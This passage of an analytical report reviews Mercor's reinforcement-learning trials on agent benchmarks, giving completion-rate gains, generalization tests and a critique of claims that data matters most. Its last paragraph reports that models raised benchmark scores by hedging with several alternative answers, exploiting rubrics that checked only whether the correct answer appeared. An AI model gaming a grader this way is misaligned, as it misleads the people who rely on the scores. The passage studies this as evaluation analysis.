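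That guide, from September, describes the most thorough of the trials. Training on 1,928 tasks raised a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model's completion rate from 16.1% to 27.3%. Most of the improvement carried over to a different harness, and Mercor released the training code and the model so that others could check the work. The guide concluded that data mattered more than the training algorithm, because the best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points and training as a whole added 10 to 12. But training as a whole includes the algorithm and the computing as well as the data, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

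The guide contains better evidence that accurate grading, one kind of quality, matters. The model had trouble learning tasks that the software graded by comparing files before and after the model's work. The comparisons were inaccurate, and the model could learn the tasks once the team switched to a more accurate tool. More tasks graded the same faulty way would probably have helped little.

In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) tested whether February's model had improved outside Mercor's main benchmark. Two of the three tests came from other organizations.

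| Test | GLM-4.7 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| APEX, professional questions without tools (Mercor) | 52.5% | 58.2% |
| Toolathalon, tasks with many software tools | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| GDPval, work from 44 occupations (wins and ties) | 55.0% | 62.7% |

The GDPval figure comes from a single run. On APEX, one of the largest gains was in medicine, although the training tasks covered only law, consulting and finance. Robinson attributes this to better working habits, such as keeping important details in the final answer. That makes it more likely that the model really improved, but it also means cheaper tasks might teach the same habits. The gain in medicine fits poorly with Foody's own argument for buying data in every field, which is that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius".

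In July, Mercor found that models were raising their scores on its benchmark by giving several alternative answers, since the rubrics checked only whether the correct one appeared. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company revised the tasks and had its judge model give no credit for such hedging. The share of tasks completed then fell by more than 20% for some older models. All three of Mercor's training trials used the earlier version. February's trained model wrote final answers about three times as long as its base model's, which could have helped it under the old rubrics. Hedging probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, given the gains on outside tests, but Mercor would have to grade the old answers with the new judge to find out how much it explains.
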